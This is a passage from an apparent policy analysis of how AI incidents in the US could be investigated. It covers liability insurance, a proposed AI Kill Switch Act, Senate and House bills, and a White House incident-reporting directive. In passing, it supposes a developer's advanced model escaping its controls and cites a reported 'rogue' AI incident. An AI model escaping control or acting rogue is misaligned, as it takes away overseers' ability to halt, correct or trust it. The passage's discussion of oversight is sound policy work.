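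An insurer mainly needs to know whether a policy covers the loss, so it may stop investigating once it knows. Some insurers are also adding AI exclusions to their policies, and a very large developer may prefer to bear its own losses. The proposal's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a bigger market for such insurance. Insurance is a plausible way to collect evidence on thousands of ordinary failures, but a poor substitute for a public investigation when a developer's most advanced model escapes its controls.

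### Bills in Congress

Congress has spent more effort on controlling AI models than on investigating them. In July 2026, lawmakers proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let federal authorities halt models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). A bipartisan group of six House members proposed independent security audits by firms or individuals accredited by the Commerce Department. These auditors could find weak controls before an incident, but someone else would have to explain any incident that occurred.

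*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If the draft overrode the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois without an adequate replacement, a future investigator could receive fewer reports. The bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner days later.

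Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a Department of Artificial Intelligence that would approve advanced systems before release. Their bill would also ban superintelligence and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If the new department also investigated incidents, it would resemble the single body in the hospital example and might have to examine its own decision to approve the agent.

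The White House acted before Congress when, in October, its new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the reporting process. His department uses AI models in military operations, so he would be an awkward person to receive a report about one of its suppliers.
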